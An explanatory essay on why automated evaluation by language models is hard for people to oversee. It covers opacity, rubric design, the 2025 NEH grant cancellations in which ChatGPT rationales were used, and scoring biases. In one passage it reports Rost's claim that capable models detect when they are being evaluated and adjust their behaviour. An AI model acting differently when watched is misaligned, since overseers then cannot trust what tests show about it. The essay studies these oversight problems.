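# Opacity in automated evaluation and the difficulty of human oversight

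## What is delegated, and what makes a judgment opaque

Automated evaluation is the use of software to decide how well something meets a standard. Statistical tools have scored loan applicants and criminal defendants for decades. Organisations now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models accept a standard written in ordinary prose and return a verdict on almost any text. They rate news sources, grade essays and screen applications. In 2025, US government staff used ChatGPT to help pick out humanities grants for cancellation. An evaluation pipeline is the chain of steps, some run by models and some by people, that turns a case into a decision. Both the organisations that rely on a pipeline and the people whose work it judges need some way to find its mistakes. Opacity makes those mistakes hard to find, starting with the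 kind of judgment the pipeline makes.

### Judging, measuring and predicting

An evaluative judgment is a verdict on how well something meets a standard that needs interpretation, such as "reliable", "deserving" or "well argued". It differs from a measurement, such as the number of words in an essay, which two people can count and compare. It also differs from a prediction. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), a philosophical account of what it takes to explain a machine-learning system, uses the example of a bank's risk model that estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan. The bank can check that estimate some years later by seeing whether the applicant repaid.

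That later event is very useful to critics. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, recounts two findings about the tool. The researchers Dressel and Farid found it only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending, and the news organisation ProPublica found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate for others. Both findings depend on knowing who went on to reoffend.

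Nothing comparable happens after the verdict "deserving". The rejected project goes without money, and a funded project that fails may still have deserved the grant when it applied. Designers therefore check automated verdicts against human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which several people rate each item, the designers merge the ratings into one "gold label", and they take high agreement with those labels as a sign of a good evaluator. But if the criteria are ambiguous, or the raters disagree on principle, an item may have no single correct label. In the paper's experiments, the usual procedure could select an evaluator that performed up to 34% worse than the one alternative procedures selected.

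Evaluative judgments can be wrong, though their errors are harder to see. People can disagree about whether a borderline essay is "well argued", but many verdicts would still be clearly mistaken. For example, if a marker fails an essay because the scanner skipped two pages, the grade is wrong by any standard.

Some systems mix prediction with evaluation. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm was in effect predicting how examiners would have judged students' work. Because nobody sat the exams, there were no results to show whether the teachers' or the algorithm's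 grades were more accurate.

### Language models as evaluators

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are internal values that often number in the many billions. These values are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by developers. The procedure adjusts them in small steps until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous body of text. Further training, partly on people's ratings of sample answers, makes the model better at following instructions. Zednik points out that networks often learn representations of abstract properties that do not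 map neatly onto single parameters. Reading all the weights would not by itself show whether the model stores a concept such as "reliable", or where.

To make an evaluator out of such a model, someone writes a prompt containing an instruction, the case to judge and usually a rubric (the written criteria and any weights attached to them). The model continues the text with a score, a label or a ranking, and often with a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict. The technical literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes its spread to the cost and scarcity of human evaluators. Researchers first used it mainly to grade the output of other models, but the same set-up works on a grant application. The designer can include a few worked examples in the prompt, instruct the model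 to write out intermediate steps before the verdict, or run several models and combine their answers. The survey also lists recurring faults in LLM evaluators. They respond to the length of an answer and to the order in which the prompt presents the candidates, they favour output from models similar to themselves, and they occasionally invent criteria that are not in the instructions.

Because the program picks tokens by probability, one case can receive different verdicts on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test in which evaluators scored each response ten times, with some randomness left in the choice of tokens. At least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most frequent score for that response. A designer can reduce the randomness, which makes the verdict more repeatable but not more accurate.

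### From the standard to the appeal

A charitable fund might receive 10,000 applications for small grants. Its trustees agree on the standard that a project should clearly benefit its neighbourhood and have a credible plan. Staff turn this into a rubric that gives points for naming the people who will benefit and for a budget that adds up. In doing so, they settle many questions the trustees left open. Software then gathers the evidence, perhaps the application form and the first eight pages of any attachment. Finally, a model returns a verdict of pass or reject and a rationale of about a paragraph.

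The next step may be human oversight, which the EDPS defines as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In the fund's case, this person is a grants officer who looks at some or all of the verdicts. The fund then notifies each applicant of the outcome, and applicants who disagree can appeal if the fund allows appeals.

Some information is lost between steps. The officer may read the rationale without having seen the prompt, and the applicant may receive two sentences that mention neither. As the EDPS notes, even the single recommendation on the officer's screen often reflects a series of analytical steps and smaller decisions that the system has already made. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline with many such steps to rate news outlets. They named the illusion of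 knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification "epistemia".

Suppose that 2,000 of the fund's applications meet its standard, meaning that a careful panel with unlimited time would pass them. The evaluator passes 85% of these and wrongly passes 10% of the other 8,000.

| | Meets the standard | Falls short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 1,700 | 800 | 2,500 |
| Evaluator rejects | 300 | 7,200 | 7,500 |
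| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The verdict is right in 8,900 cases out of 10,000, but the fund sees only the totals of 2,500 passes and 7,500 rejections. Of the rejections, 300, or one in 25, are mistakes, and nothing on the list of rejected applications identifies them. The careful panel is also hypothetical. Its members would never agree on some applications, and for those the table's division between "meets" and "falls short" has no clear basis.

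### What deliberation requires

When a fund gives applications to a human panel, it hopes for deliberative judgment, in which the panel reaches a verdict by weighing reasons for and against under a standard, and can still revise the verdict and answer for it. Such judgment requires four things of an assessor. She must understand the standard well enough to apply it to cases the rubric's author never imagined, such as a tool library that leaves the "beneficiaries" box empty but describes them at length in its plan. She must weigh reasons, so that a thin budget counts against the project and strong local support counts for it, each to a degree that depends on the rest of the application. She must be open to revision: if a colleague points out that the full budget is on page nine, she reconsiders because of what page nine contains. And she must be answerable. Rost adopts the political scientist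 Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which others can observe what an agent does, a competent body can require the agent to justify it, and that body can impose consequences if the justification fails.

Human assessors often fall short of the four requirements. They get tired, they rely on first impressions, and some never reconsider anything. The fund is still entitled to ask them to meet all four. The requirements don't mention brains, so they don't rule out a computer program in advance. We need evidence to tell whether an LLM evaluator understands a standard or weighs reasons, and that evidence needs careful interpretation. A model that changes its verdict after an objection, for example, may be responding to the strength of the objection or only to the fact that someone objected. Answerability, however, has to come from the fund, because a model has no job or reputation to lose.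 To answer for a verdict, someone at the fund must be able to find out how the model reached it.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most influential definition of opacity in 2009, writing about computer simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. In Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

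Much depends on what "relevant" means, which Humphreys did not spell out. Zednik suggests that an element is a step or a momentary state in the process, and that it is relevant if a person can cite it to explain another step or the final output. For a verdict, the elements that matter are those that bear on whether it is justified. These include the fact that the software dropped everything after page eight, but not the voltage in a particular chip.

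Taken literally, the definition is easy to satisfy, because a single unknown element is enough. Partly for this reason, San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and that the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or at one time than at another. Once the grants officer reads the prompt, the pipeline is less opaque to her, but not to any applicant. If the developer then replaces the model with a newer version, what she learned about the old one may no longer hold, a difficulty that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls "update opacity".

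Humphreys thought that simulations are essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, extends the point to language models, arguing that at present neither users nor engineers can follow in real time the steps that lead to an output. Whether this opacity is permanent depends on the sense in which following the computation is impossible. San Pedro ties the impossibility to a person's cognitive capacities, which he assumes are fixed. Zednik takes it in a practical sense, relative to limited time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis can reduce the opacity. Zednik's reading fits the evaluation pipeline better, since the officer could learn much of what she does not know about a verdict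 if she were given time and access.

Human minds are opaque as well. An earlier post on Crooked Timber (2026) observes that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us even where we can track their inputs and outputs. But opacity at one level need not prevent accountable judgment at another. Zednik allows explanations of a system in physical terms, in mathematical terms or in terms of reasons, and institutions that employ human assessors have always worked with reasons. A panel chair can ask an assessor why she rejected the tool library, compare her answer with her other verdicts and overrule her if the answer is poor, all without examining her brain. The comparison with humans supports LLM evaluators only to the extent that their stated reasons helped produce their verdicts, and Silva and colleagues count unreliable and invented rationales among the known weaknesses of the method.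 People misreport their own reasons too, so the difference may be one of degree.

### Where the opacity comes from, and for whom

Humphreys's definition leaves open why a person lacks the knowledge. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out. A company or a state may keep a system secret, or the person may lack the technical skill to read it. The scale and form of the computation may also be an obstacle, because it optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once and does not break down into steps that people can reason with. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI in medicine, calls this last source "cognitive mismatch".

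The remedies differ accordingly. Rost treats COMPAS as opaque almost entirely because of secrecy, since it is a simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade-secret protection did not keep it closed. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It let judges keep using the tool but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Disclosing the method would remove most of this opacity. Secrecy also played a part in the Ofqual affair. The EDPS reports that when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements.

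Disclosure does little for someone who cannot use the information disclosed. Burrell calls this "technical illiteracy", but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that the phrase is too narrow because people have other practical limits too. An officer who must clear sixty applications by Friday may understand every line of the prompt but have no time to trace how even one verdict was reached.

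Neither disclosure nor training is enough to overcome cognitive mismatch. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains this as the possibility that the quantities a network constructs from its input may have no clear meaning even to scientists who know the subject well. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposed addressing both lack of skill and mismatch by building systems that explain themselves. An LLM evaluator already produces explanations on request, but these are also generated text, and someone has to establish that they report what determined the verdict. According to Rost, the most capable models pose an even harder problem because some detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to weights and training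 logs would not establish how they act elsewhere. He hypothesises more broadly that disclosure becomes less effective as systems surpass their overseers, based on six cases that he rated alone.

These sources of opacity affect the people in the fund's pipeline differently. The model's developer has plenty of technical skill and faces no trade secret. Its engineers chose the architecture and the training procedure but not the parameter values, and they cannot tell from those values why application 4,117 failed. They have probably never seen the fund's rubric either. The fund knows its rubric and its applicants, but if it rents the model from a company, it does not know what the training data contained and may not hear of every change to the model. The officer sees a verdict, a rationale, and whatever else the software shows her in the minutes she has.

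The applicant may not even know that a model took part; the EDPS warns that people are not always aware of automated decisions about them. She also needs different information from the engineers. In Zednik's loan example, software engineers need to know which internal variables turn an input into an output so that they can change them. An auditor needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The loan applicant wants to know which facts about her counted, for instance that a low income led to the refusal. Zednik argues that for the applicant and the auditor, transparency depends less on looking inside the system than on "looking out" at the features of the world that its output tracks. Similarly, the fund's applicant could not use the model's weights if they were published, but if she learned that the evaluator had processed only eight pages of her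 attachment, she could point out what it had missed on the ninth.

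## Turning a standard into instructions and evidence

People settle much of an automated verdict before any model runs, when they interpret the standard, choose the criteria, and decide which documents the software will pass to the model. Whoever set the charitable fund's eight-page limit probably saw it as a way to save money, but it also helped define what counted as a deserving project.

### What the rubric leaves open

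Every rubric contains terms that its author did not define. In the fund's standard, "neighbourhood" could mean a street, a postal district or a scattered group of people who share a language. A human panel usually discovers the gap at its first awkward case. The members argue about it, and the chair can write down the answer so that the panel treats the next case the same way.

An LLM evaluator usually processes each application in a separate run, so it has no record of earlier cases unless someone supplies one. It also returns its verdict on an unclear case in the same form as any other, so the staff may never learn that the meaning of "neighbourhood" was in doubt. It applies a meaning drawn from its training text, whose authors used the word for purposes unrelated to the fund's. A developer who replaces the model may therefore change the fund's working definition of the word without changing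 the rubric.

Leaving a term open can be sensible, because a tight definition excludes good cases its author didn't foresee. But someone then has to decide how the term applies in each case. If the fund gives a model an open term without guidance, it delegates interpreting the standard as well as reading the applications.

### Explicit criteria that measure the wrong thing

A rubric can define every term and still not measure the quality it is supposed to measure. Specialists in educational testing call the degree to which a score reflects that quality "construct validity". For example, the fund wants credible plans, and its rubric gives a point for a budget that adds up. Two markers would agree on that item every time, but an unrealistic budget can also add up. If the model gave the same scores as the markers, that would only show that it could apply the item.

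The budget item leaves out part of what makes a plan credible, such as whether the prices are realistic. Other items measure something irrelevant. For example, an applicant who pays a professional bid-writer will fill in every box and score points for it. Limits on the evidence can also distort a criterion. An eight-page cut-off changes "has a credible budget" to "has a credible budget in the first eight pages", which penalises applicants who put their finances in an appendix.

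### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and public programmes. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grantees sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and traced it to executive orders that President Trump issued early in 2025. One of them directed agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed, and to identify grantees who had received money to provide or advance DEI. NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one low, medium, high or not applicable for its connection to DEI and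 the other subjects in the orders.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, and neither had any experience of administering grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of keywords he called "Detection Codes", which included "diversity", "tribal", "immigrants", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The keyword list was explicit, so anyone could rerun the search and get the same matches, but a match shows only that a word appears in a description. The statute governing the NEH would also match, because it authorises support for work that reflects the "diversity" of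 American heritage, including the culture of "tribal" communities.

Fox then turned to grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. He submitted each description to ChatGPT with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual answer of less than 120 characters, with yes or no first and then a brief explanation.

Fox supplied no definition of DEI and admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. His own rough idea came out when a lawyer asked how he determined what counted as a minority, and he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". McMahon, drawing on dictionaries and an appeals court ruling, treats DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. A project on Dutch colonial architecture arguably fits Fox's description because it is about a culture, but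 it hardly fits McMahon's.

The words "at all" also set a very low threshold. The executive order concerned money for providing or advancing DEI, but almost any project about people relates to diversity in some way. The format of a question can change the verdict even when the substance stays the same. Here, the 120-character limit made careful weighing less likely because it left no room to compare considerations. A model generates text in order, so the explanation could not influence the yes or no before it unless the version Fox used did some reasoning first.

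Fox and Cavanaugh also gave the model very little to go on. Cavanaugh testified that they relied on the descriptions in the NEH's spreadsheet and did not consult the applications or the project websites. McMahon quotes many of the answers that came back, including these:

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It preserves and celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
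| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building and waste codes | It highlights how the industry influenced municipal officials |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| A new pavilion for a whaling museum | It aims to create an inclusive and impactful experience |

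The undefined term and the low threshold are the more likely causes of these answers. A lack of evidence does not explain them, although fuller documents might have helped with some grants. The description of the plastics project, for example, made clear that its subject was industry and municipal regulation. The judge chose several of these examples to show how incoherent the classifications were, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require first deciding what DEI meant.

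Fox put the answers under the heading "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets he used to select grants for termination. According to McMahon, neither Fox nor the government could identify any case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters and sent them with McDonald's typed signature. The letters cited the President's agenda and did not include the rationales.

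ChatGPT's influence on the outcome is hard to isolate. McDonald testified that the aim was to get as close as possible to a "clean slate". The lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained. The judge counts 1,057 grants that officials terminated because of a perceived link to DEI. With a stricter prompt, Fox might have had fewer written reasons for cancelling grants but still cancelled many of the same ones.

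The prompt became known through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the judge ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, who acts with the advice of a National Council on the Humanities, and no statute gave DOGE power to terminate them. McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had decided which grants to end, so she held on statutory grounds that the terminations were *ultra vires*, or beyond legal authority. The terminations would have been unlawful even if the two men had read every application in full.

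She also found two constitutional violations. The First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing a grant for private scholarship because it dislikes the viewpoint. The judge held that officials had done this by targeting grants for a perceived link to DEI, and that they had also unlawfully targeted grants for their association with the Biden administration. She held that the government had also violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants.

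The plaintiffs had also argued that terminating grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. This claim bears most directly on the quality of the evaluation, but the judge did not rule on it because the plaintiffs could obtain the same relief on their other claims. The judge therefore did not hold that an undefined term, a short description or the use of a chatbot is enough to make a decision unlawful.

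Some of McMahon's remarks on ChatGPT support the constitutional holdings. The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. She rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She also used ChatGPT's rationales as evidence for the equal protection holding, since hundreds of them linked a grant to DEI solely because it involved a protected trait. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox endorsed this rationale in his testimony, saying that the film was "focused on a singular race". The legal conclusion therefore did not require knowing what had happened inside the model.

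Her criticism of the incoherent classifications carries less legal weight. She wrote that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to eliminate grants for disfavoured ideas, whether or not the classifications made sense, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have faced the same objection. Her suggestion that ChatGPT may have given the reasons the user seemed to want was conjecture.

Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the ruling an important precedent for the principle that using AI does not excuse unconstitutional conduct. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a district court's decision does not bind them. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the order requires the government to rescind the termination letters but does not require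 it to pay the grants immediately.

The plaintiffs already had an appeal under way when the court ruled on 7 May. It concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and oral argument is set for 29 May, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs. Neither ACLS nor Feldesman mentions a government appeal against the ruling, but both were writing within days of it, and the federal government normally has 60 days to appeal in a civil case.

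### Keeping the interpretation with people

The NEH's ordinary procedure leaves interpretation entirely to people. Expert panels review a proposal, staff make a recommendation, the council considers it and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving NEH official, testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. Nobody has to define "scholarly significance" in advance, because specialists can interpret it case by case and question one another's readings. This takes far more expert time than a fund with 10,000 small applications could provide.

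In a cheaper design, experts write and test a rubric for the model to apply. At least two assessors use a draft of the rubric to score the same sample of applications independently. Where their scores differ, they work out whether one of them made a mistake or the wording is ambiguous. If the wording is ambiguous, they rewrite it or add a worked example. They then test the new version on different applications, because wording adjusted to fit one sample may not work for others.

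The fund can use the same sample to measure how much the wording matters. Suppose a panel reads 200 applications and passes 40. With the instruction to look for "any benefit to the neighbourhood", the model passes 150, including 39 of the panel's 40. With the instruction to look for an application that "names who will benefit and explains how", it passes 50, including 34 of the 40. The narrower wording cuts the wrongful passes from 111 to 16 but raises the wrongful rejections from one to six. The trustees can then choose a wording based on which kind of mistake they would rather make.

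The NEH case allows only a rough comparison of this kind. ChatGPT linked some grants to DEI that the agency's staff had marked as not applicable, but the staff and the model were answering different questions and also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of "at all", someone would have to run the same descriptions through the same model with only those words changed.

Testing a rubric this way has a modest cost. If two assessors spend 15 minutes on each of 200 applications, the fund pays for 100 hours of reading before anyone revises the rubric. The rubric may still have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what the fund wants to judge. Assessors can agree perfectly on whether a budget adds up even if that item doesn't belong in the rubric, so someone also needs to check whether it does. Even then, the model may apply criteria that aren't in the rubric.

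Point-matching leaves the model less to interpret. People list the specific points that a good answer or application should contain, and the model decides only whether the text contains each one. Researchers who evaluate search and question-answering systems call these points "nuggets". Software then combines the matches using weights that people have chosen:

score = total weight of the points matched ÷ total weight of all the points

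Suppose the fund gives a weight of 3 to naming the people who will benefit, 2 to costing the main items and 1 to naming an organiser. An application that does everything except cost the main items scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the model has overlooked costs that are in the application, the grants officer can see which point was marked as missing and look for it there, which is much easier than checking a general verdict of "not credible".

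However, small matching errors can add up. Suppose the fund requires six points and the model has a 95% chance of recognising each point that is present. If the errors are independent, an application with all six points has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of passing. Requiring any five of the six raises this to about 97%, but also passes applications that actually lack one.

Matching requires some interpretation too. "Families on the estate" may or may not be specific enough to identify who will benefit, and a sentence such as "we have not yet costed the repairs" mentions costs without giving any figures. Checking a list of points also reveals little about how the parts of a plan fit together. An applicant could name the beneficiaries, prices and organiser of a project that makes no sense, while an excellent idea that nobody anticipated would earn no credit. Applicants who learn what is on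 the list can also tailor their applications to it.

The method works best when experts know in advance what a good answer contains, as with an exam question on the causes of a particular war. It works less well for open competitions. Congress gave the NEH ten broad purposes. A short list of points that covered both an edition of Roman laws and a whaling exhibition would have to be so general that the model would again do most of the interpretation.

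If Fox and Cavanaugh had used point-matching, they would have had to state what they were looking for, such as money spent on diversity training. ChatGPT would then have had less room to classify recordings of the Boston Pops as DEI. The terminations would still have been unlawful, because DOGE lacked the authority to make them, but McDonald could have disputed the definition before anyone applied it to more than a thousand grants.

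## How a language model produces a verdict

Suppose the charitable fund asks a model to grade the credibility of each plan from 1 to 5. The grade is the next token (piece of text) after the prompt, so it depends on the probabilities the model computes for each possible token.

### From the prompt to a grade

Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number that identifies it. The model passes these through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

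P(token) = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

If the prompt ends with "Grade:", most of the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. Some will fall on other tokens, such as "The" or "Four", so the designer has to word the end of the prompt carefully and decide which tokens count as which answer. In *Not ready for the bench*, a study of how models interpret insurance contracts, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ended their prompts with "Final answer is:" and added together the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES".

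Say the model gives grades 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. The software can take the likeliest grade, which is 4. It can draw a grade at random according to the probabilities. Or it can compute the expected score, which is the sum of each grade times its probability:

expected score = (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.6

If the pass mark is 4, the application passes when the software uses the most likely grade but fails when it uses the expected score. If the software draws a grade at random, the application passes six times in ten. The model does the same computation in all three cases, and a grants officer who sees only "pass" or "fail" cannot tell which rule the software applied.

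Taking only the likeliest grade discards information. A second application with probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 on grades 3, 4 and 5 has an expected score of 4.4, but its likeliest grade is also 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss as a main source of inconsistency between scores and direct comparisons. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave four models pairs of chatbot responses, one of which people had preferred, and checked whether the models favoured the same one. Expected scores did better than likeliest grades in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models scored each response separately, without explaining themselves first, using expected scores raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Ties explain part of the gain. GPT-4o's likeliest grades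 tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the expected scores picked the preferred response 72% of the time.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat single grades. However, the best range of grades to offer varied with the model and the dataset.

A probability of 0.40 on grade 4 means that the model has a 40% chance of writing "4" next. This can differ from the chance that the application deserves a 4. Finding out how the two are related requires comparing the model's probabilities with human verdicts on the same cases.

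### What each stage of training adds

A language model gets its vocabulary, facts and word associations from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that this training also affects how models perform tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. When asked to decode a simple cipher, which has exactly one right answer, GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time if it was an improbable one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the paper claims only that improbable answers are harder for models, not impossible. If models used as evaluators have the same tendency, they may have more difficulty reaching an unusual verdict on an application that closely resembles thousands of others.

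Pre-trained models do not always produce the most common continuation. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model completes it with 12, although 11 almost always follows "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text. The examples in the prompt change which patterns the model draws on, so a few worked examples in a rubric can change its verdicts.

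Further training on instructions and people's preferences affects verdicts in ways that are hard to predict. Purushothama and colleagues gave several models 138 hypothetical insurance disputes before and after this training. Llama-3.1-8B judged that the insurance covered the loss in 80 disputes before the training and in none after it, while Gemma-7b's count rose from 39 to 131. In 84 of the disputes, most human respondents thought the insurance covered the loss. The training can also make a model's answers look more certain. The probabilities from OLMo-2-7B ranged from 0.19 to 0.56 before it and from 0.00 to 0.99 after it.

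Many evaluators also write reasoning before the grade. This lets the model work through a problem in steps, but it can also commit the model to one view of the case. For example, a model might be equally likely to open with an applicant's strong local support and then give a 5, or to open with the thin budget and then give a 2. Before it writes anything, the expected score is 3.5. Once it has written either opening, nearly all the probability is on one grade, and the software cannot detect that the other was just as likely at the start.

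Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a response averaged 0.103 when it graded immediately and 0.039 when it gave a brief explanation first. In 30 of 40 comparisons using expected scores, the models were more accurate without the explanation. Smaller models did need the explanation when choosing the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 75% to 33%. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024 and wrote short explanations, so the results may not apply to newer models trained to reason at much greater length. A model's written reasoning also does not necessarily reflect what determined the grade.

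### Cues that move a score when the merits stay the same

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) define an evaluator as biased if its scores shift systematically when the surface of an answer changes but its content does not. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made altered versions with seven kinds of cue, most of which could easily appear in a grant application. They then had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, score them from 1 to 10.

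| Cue | What the researchers changed | Possible counterpart in a grant application |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed source | Put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before the answer | The name of a well-known consultancy on the cover |
| Length | Added explanatory or transitional phrases | Padding |
| Majority opinion | Added a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, or that 87% found it unhelpful | A claim that last year's panel admired the project |
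| Cited authority | Inserted an academic-style citation | A footnote to a study |
| Tone | Added neutral, scholarly terms | The vocabulary of a professional bid-writer |
| Claimed revision | Added a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer | "This plan has been through three drafts" |
| Author's identity | Attributed the answer to a member of a social group, such as "an extremist" | The applicant's description of herself |

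Unfavourable cues led to large penalties, while favourable ones had a narrower effect. The original answers came from capable models and may have had little room to score higher, which may explain the difference. The size of the effect also depended on the cue and the subject of the question, and many altered answers kept their original scores.

Some of these cues could be legitimate evidence. A fund, for example, might reasonably give some weight to earlier reviewers' opinions, although the author's identity does not affect whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The inserted citations were only plausible, so an evaluator could justifiably lower the score if it did not recognise one. Changes in length and tone are easier to interpret because human raters confirmed that the rewritten answers were as good as the originals.

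Order matters when an evaluator compares two applications in one prompt. Suppose the model gives the tool library a 0.70 probability of being the better project when its application comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The tool library wins one comparison and loses the other, although neither application has changed. Wang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which here would give 0.575. Averaging removes the advantage of going first, but an officer who sees only the average won't know that the two runs disagreed.

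A model's preference for its own text, which Silva and colleagues call "egocentric bias", is harder to measure. At the fund, this bias could favour applicants who used the same model that grades them to draft their applications. But a higher average score for those applicants would not prove bias, because the model may have helped them write better applications. To detect bias, the fund would need pairs of applications that human assessors rate equally, one drafted with the model and one without. An unbiased evaluator would prefer each kind about equally often. Xu and colleagues' "GPT-4:" label instead tests how evaluators respond to a claim about who wrote the text, whether or not the claim is true.

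### Associations that direct questions miss

Models can also pick up associations between social groups and other concepts from their training text. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such associations in eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudiced output. Standard tests found little bias in GPT-4, one of the eight. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 declined to choose 98% of the time.

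The researchers then adapted an indirect test from psychology. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, with a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. They scored the result as follows:

bias = share of wedding words paired with Julia + share of office words paired with Ben − 1

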